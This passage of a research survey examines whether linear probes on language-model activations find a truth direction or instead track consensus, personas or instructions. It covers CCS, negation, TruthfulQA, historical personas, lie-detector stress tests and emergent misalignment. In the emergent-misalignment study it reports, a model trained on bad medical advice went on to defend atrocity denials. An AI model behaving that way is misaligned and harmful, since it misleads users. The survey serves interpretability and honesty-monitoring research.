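A direction found from city locations thus controls the model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that the model uses it. But the direction in the last row, which Marks and Tegmark built from text with no factual content, also moved the verdicts a long way, even though probes trained on such text did worse than chance on some true/false datasets. They suggest this is because truth and text probability correlate at 0.95 for these Spanish statements. Truth and common belief presumably correlate even more closely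 there, so a direction that tracks whether people accept a statement should also move the verdicts.

### Contrast-consistent search

The label-free method that Burns and colleagues developed is called contrast-consistent search, usually shortened to CCS. It starts from a yes/no question and turns it into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The researcher records the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is the final word, so the researcher subtracts the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to reduce this loss, averaged over all the questions:

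L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when the probe gives one of the answers a probability of 0.

For the question "Does cracking your knuckles give you arthritis?", a probe might output p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.3. The consistency loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, and the total is 0.10. To get an answer, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75, so the answer is "Yes". The table compares this probe with others on the same pair.

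| Probe's output | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the myth | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Leans towards the facts | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects both answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Certain of the myth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain of the facts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

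The CCS loss penalizes indecision and contradiction, but it is the same whether the probe follows a myth or the facts. It also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings in their evaluation and kept the more accurate one, so a CCS probe could not score below 50%.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers reached 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards one of the options, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Most of the datasets had little to do with facts about the world. In some, the task was to judge whether a film review was positive or which of two endings suited a story.

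Another experiment in the same paper bears on the writer hypothesis. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, so that a model imitating its context would continue with wrong answers. This hardly affected most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues also found that a series of correctly answered questions affected the model in much the same way, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy only because it was unusual input. The result therefore fits the idea that CCS found a signal that follows the facts while the output follows a mistaken writer, but does not establish it.

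The consistency requirement also contributed little. Burns and colleagues reached 70.1% accuracy by simply taking the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. CCS also did badly in Marks and Tegmark's intervention test. With statements about city locations and their negations in the 13B model, its direction had effects of 0.31 and 0.73, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 for the difference in means.

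### Negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested the first generation of probes on statements negated with the word "not". They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and it was 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts. On negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. They then trained new classifiers on all the original statements plus 550 negated statements about companies. These were only 53% to 60% accurate on the negated facts.

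A probe that found no useful signal in negated sentences would score about 50% on them. A lower score means the probe tends to label a sentence the same way with or without "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest a feature that would have this effect, which they call close association. For example, "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" are closely associated with or without the negation.

CCS did no better on these statements. Its loss was close to zero, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In two of the three layers, its average output was at least 0.97 for plain statements and below 0.04 for negated ones. It had mostly detected negation, even though subtracting the averages should have removed that difference.

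Bao and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the models. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, and counted anything above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This threshold is low, but the trend is clear. To check that the probes were not creating the structure themselves, they also tested a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random parameters. AUC on one topic was between 0.50 and 0.58 in that copy, compared with 1.0 in the trained model.

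The direction also depends on the training statements. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), an independent researcher studied Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. A direction found from plain statements had an AUC of 0.981 on other plain statements but 0.079 on negated ones, almost a complete reversal. A direction found from both plain and negated statements reached 0.954 on the negated ones. So even this small model contained information about whether negated statements were true, and the original direction mixed truth with something that flips when a sentence contains "not".

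Better probes and larger models have therefore largely answered the objection from negation, although a detector of consensus would pass this test too.

### A named character's opinion

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a more basic weakness in methods without labels. They proved that any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, has a probe with a perfect score. If *h* is 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't, the probe outputs p⁺ = *h* and p⁻ = 1 − *h*. Its consistency loss is [*h* − *h*]² = 0, and its confidence loss is also 0 because one of the two outputs is always 0. A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. For any CCS probe and any other way of sorting the questions, there is a probe with exactly the same loss that sorts them that way.

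These theorems don't establish which probe the search will find, so the researchers ran experiments, mainly on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers used unsupervised methods to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The methods did well until the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews then dropped to 50%, and many CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by which word had been added.

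The researchers then replaced the random words with a character. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and stated, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. The outputs of the unsupervised probes matched Alice's opinion and depended little on the review itself. This is close to what the writer hypothesis predicts, but the researchers point out another possible explanation. Each prompt contains Alice's verdict followed by a proposed answer, so the probes may only have detected whether the two words were the same, which would not require a representation of anyone's beliefs.

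A third experiment made such word matching harder. The task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. It gave worked examples but left the last question open. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, predicted the answer Alice would give about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods, one of which finds the direction of greatest variation, continued to identify companies correctly. Chinchilla's activations evidently contained both the right answer and something that matched Alice's answer, and which one CCS found depended largely on the random starting point.

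Chinchilla may still have had a truth direction despite these results. A probe trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, and plots of the activations showed the reviews grouped by sentiment within the larger groups for Alice's opinion. Unsupervised methods find the most prominent feature, which may not be truth. Subtracting the averages removes one unwanted feature, the final "Yes" or "No", but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either.

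Farquhar and colleagues also reject Burns's hope that a model contains only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list and check. They argue that a model predicts internet text better if it represents superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Such beliefs are roughly as consistent as knowledge, so further consistency requirements would not exclude them. Some evidence supports the idea that models represent several points of view at once. In 2024 work described by Schouten and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues gave models short stories in which the main character's belief could be wrong. Linear probes recovered both what the character believed and what was true in the story.

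### Sensitivity to preceding text

If a truth direction follows the facts, irrelevant text in front of a statement should not change the statement's position along it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, using four probing methods on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They measured a statement's score alone, after a related premise, after an unrelated premise, and after random characters.

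Suppose a statement scores 0.5 alone and 0.8 after a premise that supports it, an effect of 0.3. If random characters in the same place raise the score to 0.6, the error is 0.1 / 0.3, or a third of the premise's effect. Schouten and colleagues found that the probes responded to relevant premises, but that text that should have made no difference often changed the scores too. The kind of error varied with the layer, the model and the data.

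Part of their design addresses the writer hypothesis. In one example, the prompt contains a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, followed by a claim that the statement "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" is incorrect. This false claim should move a signal away from "December" if the signal depends on what the writer asserts, but should have no effect if it depends on what the model learned in training. The researchers measured departures from both patterns, and no probe can fully match both.

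Some sensitivity to context is correct. Half of their material describes a picture that the model cannot see, so the text is the only evidence for whether the children in it are wet. They also moved the premise's activations along the truth direction, which changed the score of the statement that followed. The model therefore seems to use the direction when it draws a conclusion from a premise. A scientist using this signal would need to vary the surrounding text and discard any answer that changes without good reason.

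### Unknown statements and the limits of a single direction

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that most probing studies make three unjustified assumptions.

One assumption in these studies is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line. This puts every statement into one of two classes, even statements about things the model has no knowledge of. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest a third class. They count a statement as true for a model if the model's internal knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and neither if it supports neither one strongly enough. For clear examples of the third class, they wrote statements with made-up words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

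Researchers also assume that their labels match what the model has learned. The statement "Bissau is in Congo" is labelled false, but a model whose training text never mentioned Bissau has no basis for classifying it. A probe trained on that label may then reflect the researchers' labelling more than what the model has learned. A score of 0.5 is similarly ambiguous because it can reflect uncertainty in the model or a poor probe.

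The remaining assumption is that the last token contains all the information about whether a sentence is true. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", the truth of the sentence isn't determined until "Latvia" appears, and the model may not pass that information on to the last token, the full stop. The researchers' own probe uses every token, learns which ones are informative, and gives a set of possible labels when it can't determine a single one.

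They tested it on 16 models with statements about cities, word meanings and medical treatments. Common probes did not find a veracity direction that carried over reliably, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model directly. The signals for truth and falsehood were not exact opposites, and "neither" had its own signal. This matters for microscope AI because a model may have too little support for either answer to an open scientific question, and a two-way probe would still classify a proposed answer as true or false.

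Vicidomini examined how much of the truth signal a single direction captures. The study uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". It compares the main direction of difference between the paired activations with a linear probe that can use every direction. The figures below are AUC values for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Material | Single direction | Full linear probe | Gap |
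|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts that the model knows | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from a set with many obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs that mix this set with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of the obscure facts. Vicidomini concludes that a model's truth signal is concentrated in one direction for facts it knows and more spread out for facts it doesn't. The first two rows support this only weakly, since the gap grows by just 0.011 and the first set is small. They show more clearly that both methods do worse when the model knows less. Vicidomini attributes the much larger gap in the last row to the mixture of material, because different kinds of fact have somewhat different truth directions. Either effect is a problem for someone hoping to read new science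 from a model, because a direction found on familiar facts is likely to be least reliable at the edge of what the model knows, where it would be most useful.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) followed their criticism of early probes with *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, which proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

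- **Accuracy:** it separates truths from falsehoods, at least where the model is in a position to know.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts fit together logically, for instance across a statement and its negation.
- **Uniformity:** it works the same way across subjects, so that one decoder can read it in geography and in medicine.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing output.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four criteria with linear probes. They probed the main stream of activations and individual attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Large models did well on accuracy, but their coherence was only moderate. Changing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects,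 which supports uniformity. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad were more pessimistic about whether directions generalise, but they also required probes to handle statements that were neither true nor false. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, such models can have beliefs.

However, a model can believe what most people believe, and a representation of consensus could do well on every criterion. It would be accurate wherever people are right. It could be uniform because people have opinions on every subject, and it would be useful for predicting human writing.

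Coherence is the criterion most likely to distinguish truth from majority opinion, because majority opinion can contradict itself. Suppose a third of writers accept both claim A and claim B, a third accept only A, and a third accept only B. Then two-thirds accept each claim, but only one-third accept "A and B". A signal that strictly followed the majority would mark each claim as true and their combination as false. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single statements carried over to combined statements in Llama-3.1-8B. But their statements were about matters on which writers agree, such as the locations of cities, so majority opinion would have been coherent too.

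### Why plain facts leave truth and consensus tied

Marks and Tegmark concede that their statements do not separate truth from common belief. Schouten and colleagues also acknowledge this problem, and consider their results valuable regardless of whose beliefs they are. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define truth relative to the model's own knowledge, which may include mistakes repeated in its training text.

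The way researchers collect statements makes the problem worse. To build their set of scientific facts, Azaria and Mitchell asked ChatGPT for "scientific facts that are well known to humans". Two people then checked the statements, and the researchers discarded 48 that at least one checker had questioned. This kept the labels reliable, but it also favored commonly believed statements and removed those most likely to show a difference between belief and truth.

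The final set contained 612 scientific statements. If popular opinion is wrong about six of them, a perfect detector of truth and a perfect detector of popular opinion would differ in accuracy by about one percentage point. That difference is smaller than the sampling error of about 1.5 points for the probes that Azaria and Mitchell built for Llama 2, which were about 83% accurate on this topic. If the labels of those six statements repeated the popular mistakes, the detector of popular opinion would get the higher score.

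## Tests on false statements that many people believe

A perfect detector of truth would score 100% on a test made up entirely of common misconceptions, while a perfect detector of popular opinion would score 0%. The best-known attempt at such a test is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021).

### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote them so that some people would answer falsely. They tested candidates for 437 of the questions on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and discarded any that it consistently answered correctly. They wrote the other 380 with that experience in mind but did not screen them. They judged truth by roughly the standard of a scientific article or Wikipedia, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false. Any answer that asserts nothing false passes, including "No comment".

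The best model tested, GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. In one family of models similar to GPT-3, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 only repeated that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

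Lin and colleagues considered two explanations for why larger models were less truthful. Larger models may be better at imitating what people write, including their superstitions. Or the questions may have been hard for large models for some other reason, such as odd wording, since many of the questions had been kept after a screening against the largest GPT-3. To test this, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better on these versions. Truthfulness also declined with size in the other family, which wasn't used in the screening. Small models did benefit somewhat from giving vague answers, which are rarely false, but the decline also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where vagueness doesn't help.

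These results concern what models write, so they don't settle what a truth direction follows.

TruthfulQA is now mostly of historical interest. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that models have saturated it because their training data now include it. The paper also reviews the answers from Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, that the usual multiple-choice scoring marked wrong. More than 200 of them, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct. Some of the official answers are also flawed. One states that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, which was untrue for a while after Thailand decriminalised it. A high score today may therefore reflect familiarity with the test more than an ability to tell myths from facts.

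### Probes trained on TruthfulQA

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained probes on TruthfulQA, then pushed a model's activations along the probes' directions, which made its answers more truthful. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on Llama 2 7B and tested them on other material. The table compares their accuracy with that of asking the model directly whether an answer is correct, where guessing would give 50%.

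| Method | Held-out TruthfulQA questions | Average on eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted by logistic regression | 82.3% | 54.4% |
| Probe from differences in means | 77.1% | 50.7% |
| Asking the model | 63.0% | 63.3% |

The probes had learned something specific to TruthfulQA, possibly how to recognise denials. The true answer to a question about a myth is often that nothing happens. For example, the official answer about waking a sleepwalker is "Nothing in particular happens if you wake a sleepwalker". Recognising such sentences would help little with trivia or summaries. Liu and colleagues don't identify what the probes learned, but they also conclude that a probe trained only on TruthfulQA has not found a general truth direction.

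They then trained probes on more than 40 datasets. On kinds of task that were not in the training data, accuracy rose to about 70% for Llama 2 7B and 77% for Mistral 7B. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the improvement came from the variety of datasets. This is decent evidence for a shared direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. However, most of the false answers were wrong options from multiple-choice tests or were generated by other language models, and probably few were things that many people believe. Most of the training data, like plain facts about cities, therefore does little to distinguish truth from common belief.

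### False beliefs from earlier periods

Sturgeon, Africa and Black drew on claims that well-informed people once sincerely defended, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." They chose 15 personas: ten historical figures, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they assembled statements in several categories, four of which are most relevant here. Each category had 120 statements, half on the persona's own field and half on general knowledge of the period.

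| Category | True today? | Would the persona accept it? | Example for Darwin in 1882 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-true | Yes | Yes | Species change through natural selection |
| Era-believed | No | Yes | The aether transmits light waves |
| Era-false | No | No | An invented event from before 1882 |
| Era-disbelieved | Yes | No | A truth that his contemporaries rejected |

They trained the truth probe on 1,600 plain statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, half of them true. They ran the main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the most important ones on Qwen 3 8B, a smaller model from Alibaba.

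With no persona, the probe gave era-true statements an average score of +0.41, era-believed statements (falsehoods that people of the time accepted) −1.10, and era-false statements (falsehoods they would have rejected) −0.97. Only the differences between these scores are informative, because the prompt format can shift the whole scale. Era-believed statements scored 1.51 below era-true ones and slightly below era-false ones.

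This result counts against a crude version of the consensus hypothesis, in which the score rises with the number of people who have ever sincerely asserted a claim. On that version, the claim that the aether exists should score higher than a claim about a newly invented event, and it doesn't. But old books are a small part of modern training text, and modern books mention the aether mainly to say that it doesn't exist, so a score based on the majority of all text would also be low for the aether claim.

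Sturgeon and colleagues then asked whether the model represents a persona's likely agreement with a claim separately from the claim's truth. They trained a second probe to tell era-believed claims from era-false ones, and it reached 95.2% accuracy. Its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so these two directions are almost perpendicular.

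But the second probe may not be detecting agreement. The instructions for generating the statements specified superseded theories and old misconceptions for one category and included invented historical events in the other. The probe could therefore learn to tell theories from made-up events without representing whether Darwin would have agreed with them. The truth probe's nearly equal scores for the two categories are the more useful finding, and they don't depend on how one interprets the second probe.

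The readings without a persona are weak evidence for or against the writer hypothesis, because the default speaker of a modern chatbot also rejects the aether. Testing the hypothesis requires changing the speaker.

### Changing the speaker

Sturgeon and colleagues used four methods to make the models adopt the personas. The lightest was a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, which gave the character's identity, style and limits of knowledge. The second showed the model up to 32 questions and answers about the persona's life without naming the persona. The third fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further, on 300 answers in character. The fourth, Open Character Training, starts from a written description of the character's voice and outlook. It trains the model to prefer responses that fit this description, then trains it on its own descriptions of itself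 in that role.

Llama answered every question about its identity in character when given the system prompt, and 98% of them after fine-tuning. The 32 biographical answers were enough to make it answer in character about half the time, mostly for famous people.

To measure the effect on the truth reading, the researchers compared how far the two kinds of falsehood moved:

gap = (change in era-believed score) − (change in era-false score)

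The gap is how much further era-false claims fall than era-believed claims, so falls of 1.4 and 0.5 give a gap of +0.9. In Llama the gap was +0.86 with the system prompt, +0.46 with 32 biographical answers, +0.93 with fine-tuning and +0.56 with character training, so the persona's opinions affect the reading. In Qwen, biographical answers borrowed from other personas produced no such gap, which suggests the particular character mattered there.

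The size of this effect depends a good deal on how it is measured. Sturgeon and colleagues also measured it on their scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), with a new probe for each fine-tuned model. On that scale, fine-tuning on in-character answers produced no gap in Llama (−0.03), while character training produced a gap of 0.20. After the in-character fine-tuning, era-believed claims scored 0.43 and era-true claims scored 0.86. The training had raised the score for era-believed claims by only 0.05.

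When Llama imitated Darwin, the probe scored claims about the aether well below claims about natural selection. If the probe tracked the beliefs of whoever the model was imitating, the two should have scored about the same. True statements that the persona would have rejected also did not clearly score lower, whether the persona was induced by prompting, biographical answers or fine-tuning. Both results count against the simple form of the writer hypothesis.

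The models' behaviour supports the same conclusion. The researchers had the model assert a claim in character and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama fine-tuned on in-character answers defended era-true claims 65% of the time, era-believed claims 14% and era-false claims 0.5%. It often backed down while staying in character. It was also more likely to defend claims with higher truth scores, although the correlation was weak (0.21).

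These tests don't separate truth from present-day consensus. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the era-believed claims, with instructions to produce statements that are false by modern scientific or historical consensus. Llama's training text also includes the corrections, so a detector of truth and a detector of modern opinion would both label these claims false. Separating the two requires a model whose training text ends before the correction, or a falsehood that researchers plant themselves.

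### Training that moves the truth reading

Character training moved the reading further than ordinary role-play did, and training that caused emergent misalignment moved it further still. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it harmful on unrelated subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on bad medical advice and then probed it on false statements on other subjects. The table shows Llama's results on the scale from 0 to 1, alongside results from the two tests of behaviour. In the last test, the model answers a further question whose answer depends on the false claim.

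| Training | Rise in the truth reading | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons consistently from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The first two concern era-believed claims. The 0.12 for character training is a gap relative to era-false claims, measured at an earlier layer than the 0.20 above. In the last row, the 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. The model trained on bad medical advice also defended ordinary false statements at high rates, so part of its behaviour is a general tendency to defend claims.

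The results by topic are more informative than the totals. The rise was 0.29 for denials of atrocities, 0.16 for conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landing took place in a Hollywood studio, and 0.01 for ordinary false facts. The truth direction also changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the old and new directions. With the original probe, which cannot have adapted to the change, the rise for atrocity denials was even larger, at 0.48.

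Training on bad medical advice changed the reading on the Holocaust, though the advice contains no evidence about it. A reading that depended only on what the model had learned about the world should not have changed. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes its outlook. This would fit a narrower writer hypothesis, in which the truth direction follows the beliefs of the model's default character. A system prompt would leave those beliefs alone, but deeper training could alter them. The result could also fit the truth hypothesis if training introduced an error. Either way, scientists who use a finished chatbot to get a reading on an open question would do well to repeat it on a version that has had less training after learning to predict text.

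### Misconceptions that people hold today

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski et al.) uses a dataset that covers astrology and the claim that the moon landing was staged, both of which, unlike the aether, still have many believers. The dataset contains 8,916 responses from three models, which each answered about 1,490 questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a persona such as a flat-earther.

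Von Klinski and colleagues point out a limit of the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, which placed false claims in the user's part of the conversation, so it is unclear whether the model would have made those claims itself. Sturgeon and colleagues also scored the statements as the model's own words and found little difference. Von Klinski and colleagues went further by probing answers that the models had generated.

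They first scored each answer after the prompt that produced it. A probe can do well on this test without detecting truth, because every false answer follows a persona's prompt and every true one follows the assistant's. So they also scored both answers after the persona's prompt. The table gives AUC values for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the persona's false answers tend to score higher than the true ones.

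| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements outside a chat | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Plain statements inside a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Plain statements, plus questions where the prompt demands a wrong answer | 0.98 | 0.98 |

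The 0.33 is consistent with the writer hypothesis, since that probe mostly scores the flat-earther's answer higher when the model is instructed to be a flat-earther. But the probe may instead be detecting which answer follows the instructions.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether earlier methods favored correct answers or answers that followed instructions. They asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared the correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the requested format, "[11]". Seven of the eight methods tended to rank wrong answers that followed the instruction above correct answers that didn't. The eighth tended to do the opposite, but it ranked wrong answers above correct ones on two of the other four tests.

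In another test, the prompt described a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but didn't ask the model to express that belief. The probe based on "Did you lie?" ranked the right answers higher almost every time (0.99). So in Llama that probe seems to depend more on instructions than on the character's beliefs.

The last row of the table is the researchers' own probe. Its training material includes questions that the model is told to answer incorrectly, so obeying the instruction means giving a false answer. The probe separated the assistant's answers from the persona's even when both followed the persona's prompt. It can therefore detect information about what the assistant would normally say while the model plays a conspiracy theorist.

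The poor result for plain statements outside a chat is relevant here because Sturgeon and colleagues also trained their probe on that kind of material, and a weak probe could miss a real change in what the model represents. They tested it on ordinary true and false statements inside a chat. In Llama, it reached an AUC of 0.92 at one of their two main layers but was no better than chance at the other. It also detected the large shift after training on bad medical advice, so it could detect at least some changes. The small shifts under role-play would be more convincing if measured with a probe that had passed the obedience test.

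Current misconceptions therefore lead to the same conclusion as old ones, because the assistant's answer about the shape of the Earth matches both expert opinion and the facts.

### Keeping a belief apart from the facts

If a network represents both what a speaker believes and what is true, a probe might pick up either one. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an example of text that calls for the first kind of representation, a document that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it plausibly, a model has to infer what else a person with this belief would think.

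In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of both the world and a person's beliefs about it. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers added a sentence such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained one linear probe to predict whether it was true in the story and another to predict whether Noor believed it. The two labels are opposite when Noor doesn't see the swap.

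In Mistral 7B, many attention heads carried information about what was true in the story. Most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers predicted it with more than 80% accuracy. Some individual heads carried information about both the truth and her belief.

Zhu and colleagues then shifted Mistral's activations towards "Noor believes it, and it is false". Before this, when a character had missed an event, Mistral answered only 33% of questions about the character's beliefs correctly, usually giving what was true instead. The shift raised this to 66%, but it lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% on stories where the character knew the truth. A shift in a random direction left the 33% unchanged.

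The same intervention worked less well in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories on which the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The intervention may mostly have made the model more likely to give one kind of answer.

The story supplies all the information in these experiments, including what is really in the pitcher. The results show that a network can encode two truth values for one sentence, and that these values affect its answers. They don't show that it does the same for a myth in its training text, where nobody has noted beside the myth which version is correct.

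Some behavioural evidence involves real myths. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from that year, the sentence "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and asked whether the speaker believed it. It replied that this could not be determined. Across 15 models, accuracy on such questions was 92% when the speaker's belief was true and 54% when it was false. Accuracy was 81% when someone other than the speaker held the false belief.

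*Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* attributes much of this failure to models misunderstanding the task and checking the claim instead of reporting the speaker's belief. Explicitly telling them not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 51% to 88%. As with Noor's milk, the facts interfered with the models' reporting of the belief, which is the opposite of the problem the simple writer hypothesis predicts.

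A truth probe's output can also conflict with facts the same model gives in other answers. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) prompted three models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. They kept a wrong answer, such as Hillary Clinton, only if the model gave facts that contradicted it when prompted separately. Truth probes trained on other question sets were poor at telling these wrong answers from right ones. The probes were much better at predicting whether the model would retract an answer, which the three models did at most about a quarter of the time.

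When Yang and Jia pushed the activations towards what the probe reads as "false", the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, both right and wrong. Pushing them towards "true" almost eliminated retractions. The probe had found something the models use, but it was closer to a temporary judgment than to a record of everything they had learned. For microscope AI, this suggests asking about a claim in several ways, including through separate facts that bear on it, before concluding what a model represents as true.

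### Where experts and the public disagree

The most useful claims for this debate would be ones that most text asserts but most specialists reject. Lin, Sturgeon, von Klinski and their colleagues chose claims based on who would believe them and did not count how often the training text asserts or denies them. On TruthfulQA, larger GPT-3 models repeated more myths, which suggests that the myth was often the most likely continuation of those questions. But asking what happens when you smash a mirror already brings up the superstition, so the most likely answer to that question may be less common in the corpus as a whole.

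Labels become a problem when experts disagree. TruthfulQA's official answer is that there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial for children's development, but Bang and colleagues cite research that disputes this. A probe that disagreed with the label would be marked wrong even if it was right.

Moral claims raise the same difficulty more strongly. Many of the statement pairs that Sturgeon and colleagues used to study emergent misalignment combine an approved moral view, labelled true, with its opposite. One pair contrasts the view that shoplifting is wrong with the view that it is a smart way to save money. They report that truth probes separate the two sides of their generated pairs with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.99. Observation cannot settle whether stealing is wrong, at least not in the way it settles where Baghdad is. The result is easy to explain if the probes detect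 what respectable writers endorse. The hypothesis that they detect truth needs a further assumption, either that moral claims are true in the same sense as geographical ones or that the probes pick up two different things.

A more direct test would start from surveys that put the same factual questions to specialists and the public. Researchers could keep the questions on which the two groups disagree, count how often each group's answer appears in an open training corpus, and then probe a model trained on that corpus. If the probe's results matched the specialists' answer even where it was far less common in the corpus, the majority view in the corpus could not explain the match, but the influence of trusted text still could.

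## Studies that recover geography, time and other world structure from text-trained models

Geography offers another way to study whether text-trained models follow the world or human beliefs about it, because psychologists have recorded how the maps in people's heads differ from real ones. A map also gives researchers many measurements to compare with a probe's output, rather than the single label of a true/false statement. Geography also shows how much text contains beyond what its sentences state, since newspapers hardly ever report which of two cities lies further west.

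### City maps from word statistics

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, started from the idea that writers tend to mention nearby cities together. They took samples of three to five million words from three American newspapers and chose 50 large US cities. They used latent semantic analysis, a statistical technique much older than today's language models, to give each city a list of 300 numbers based on the words around its name, so that cities appearing in similar contexts got similar numbers. A second technique then arranged the cities in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. Neither technique used geographic coordinates.

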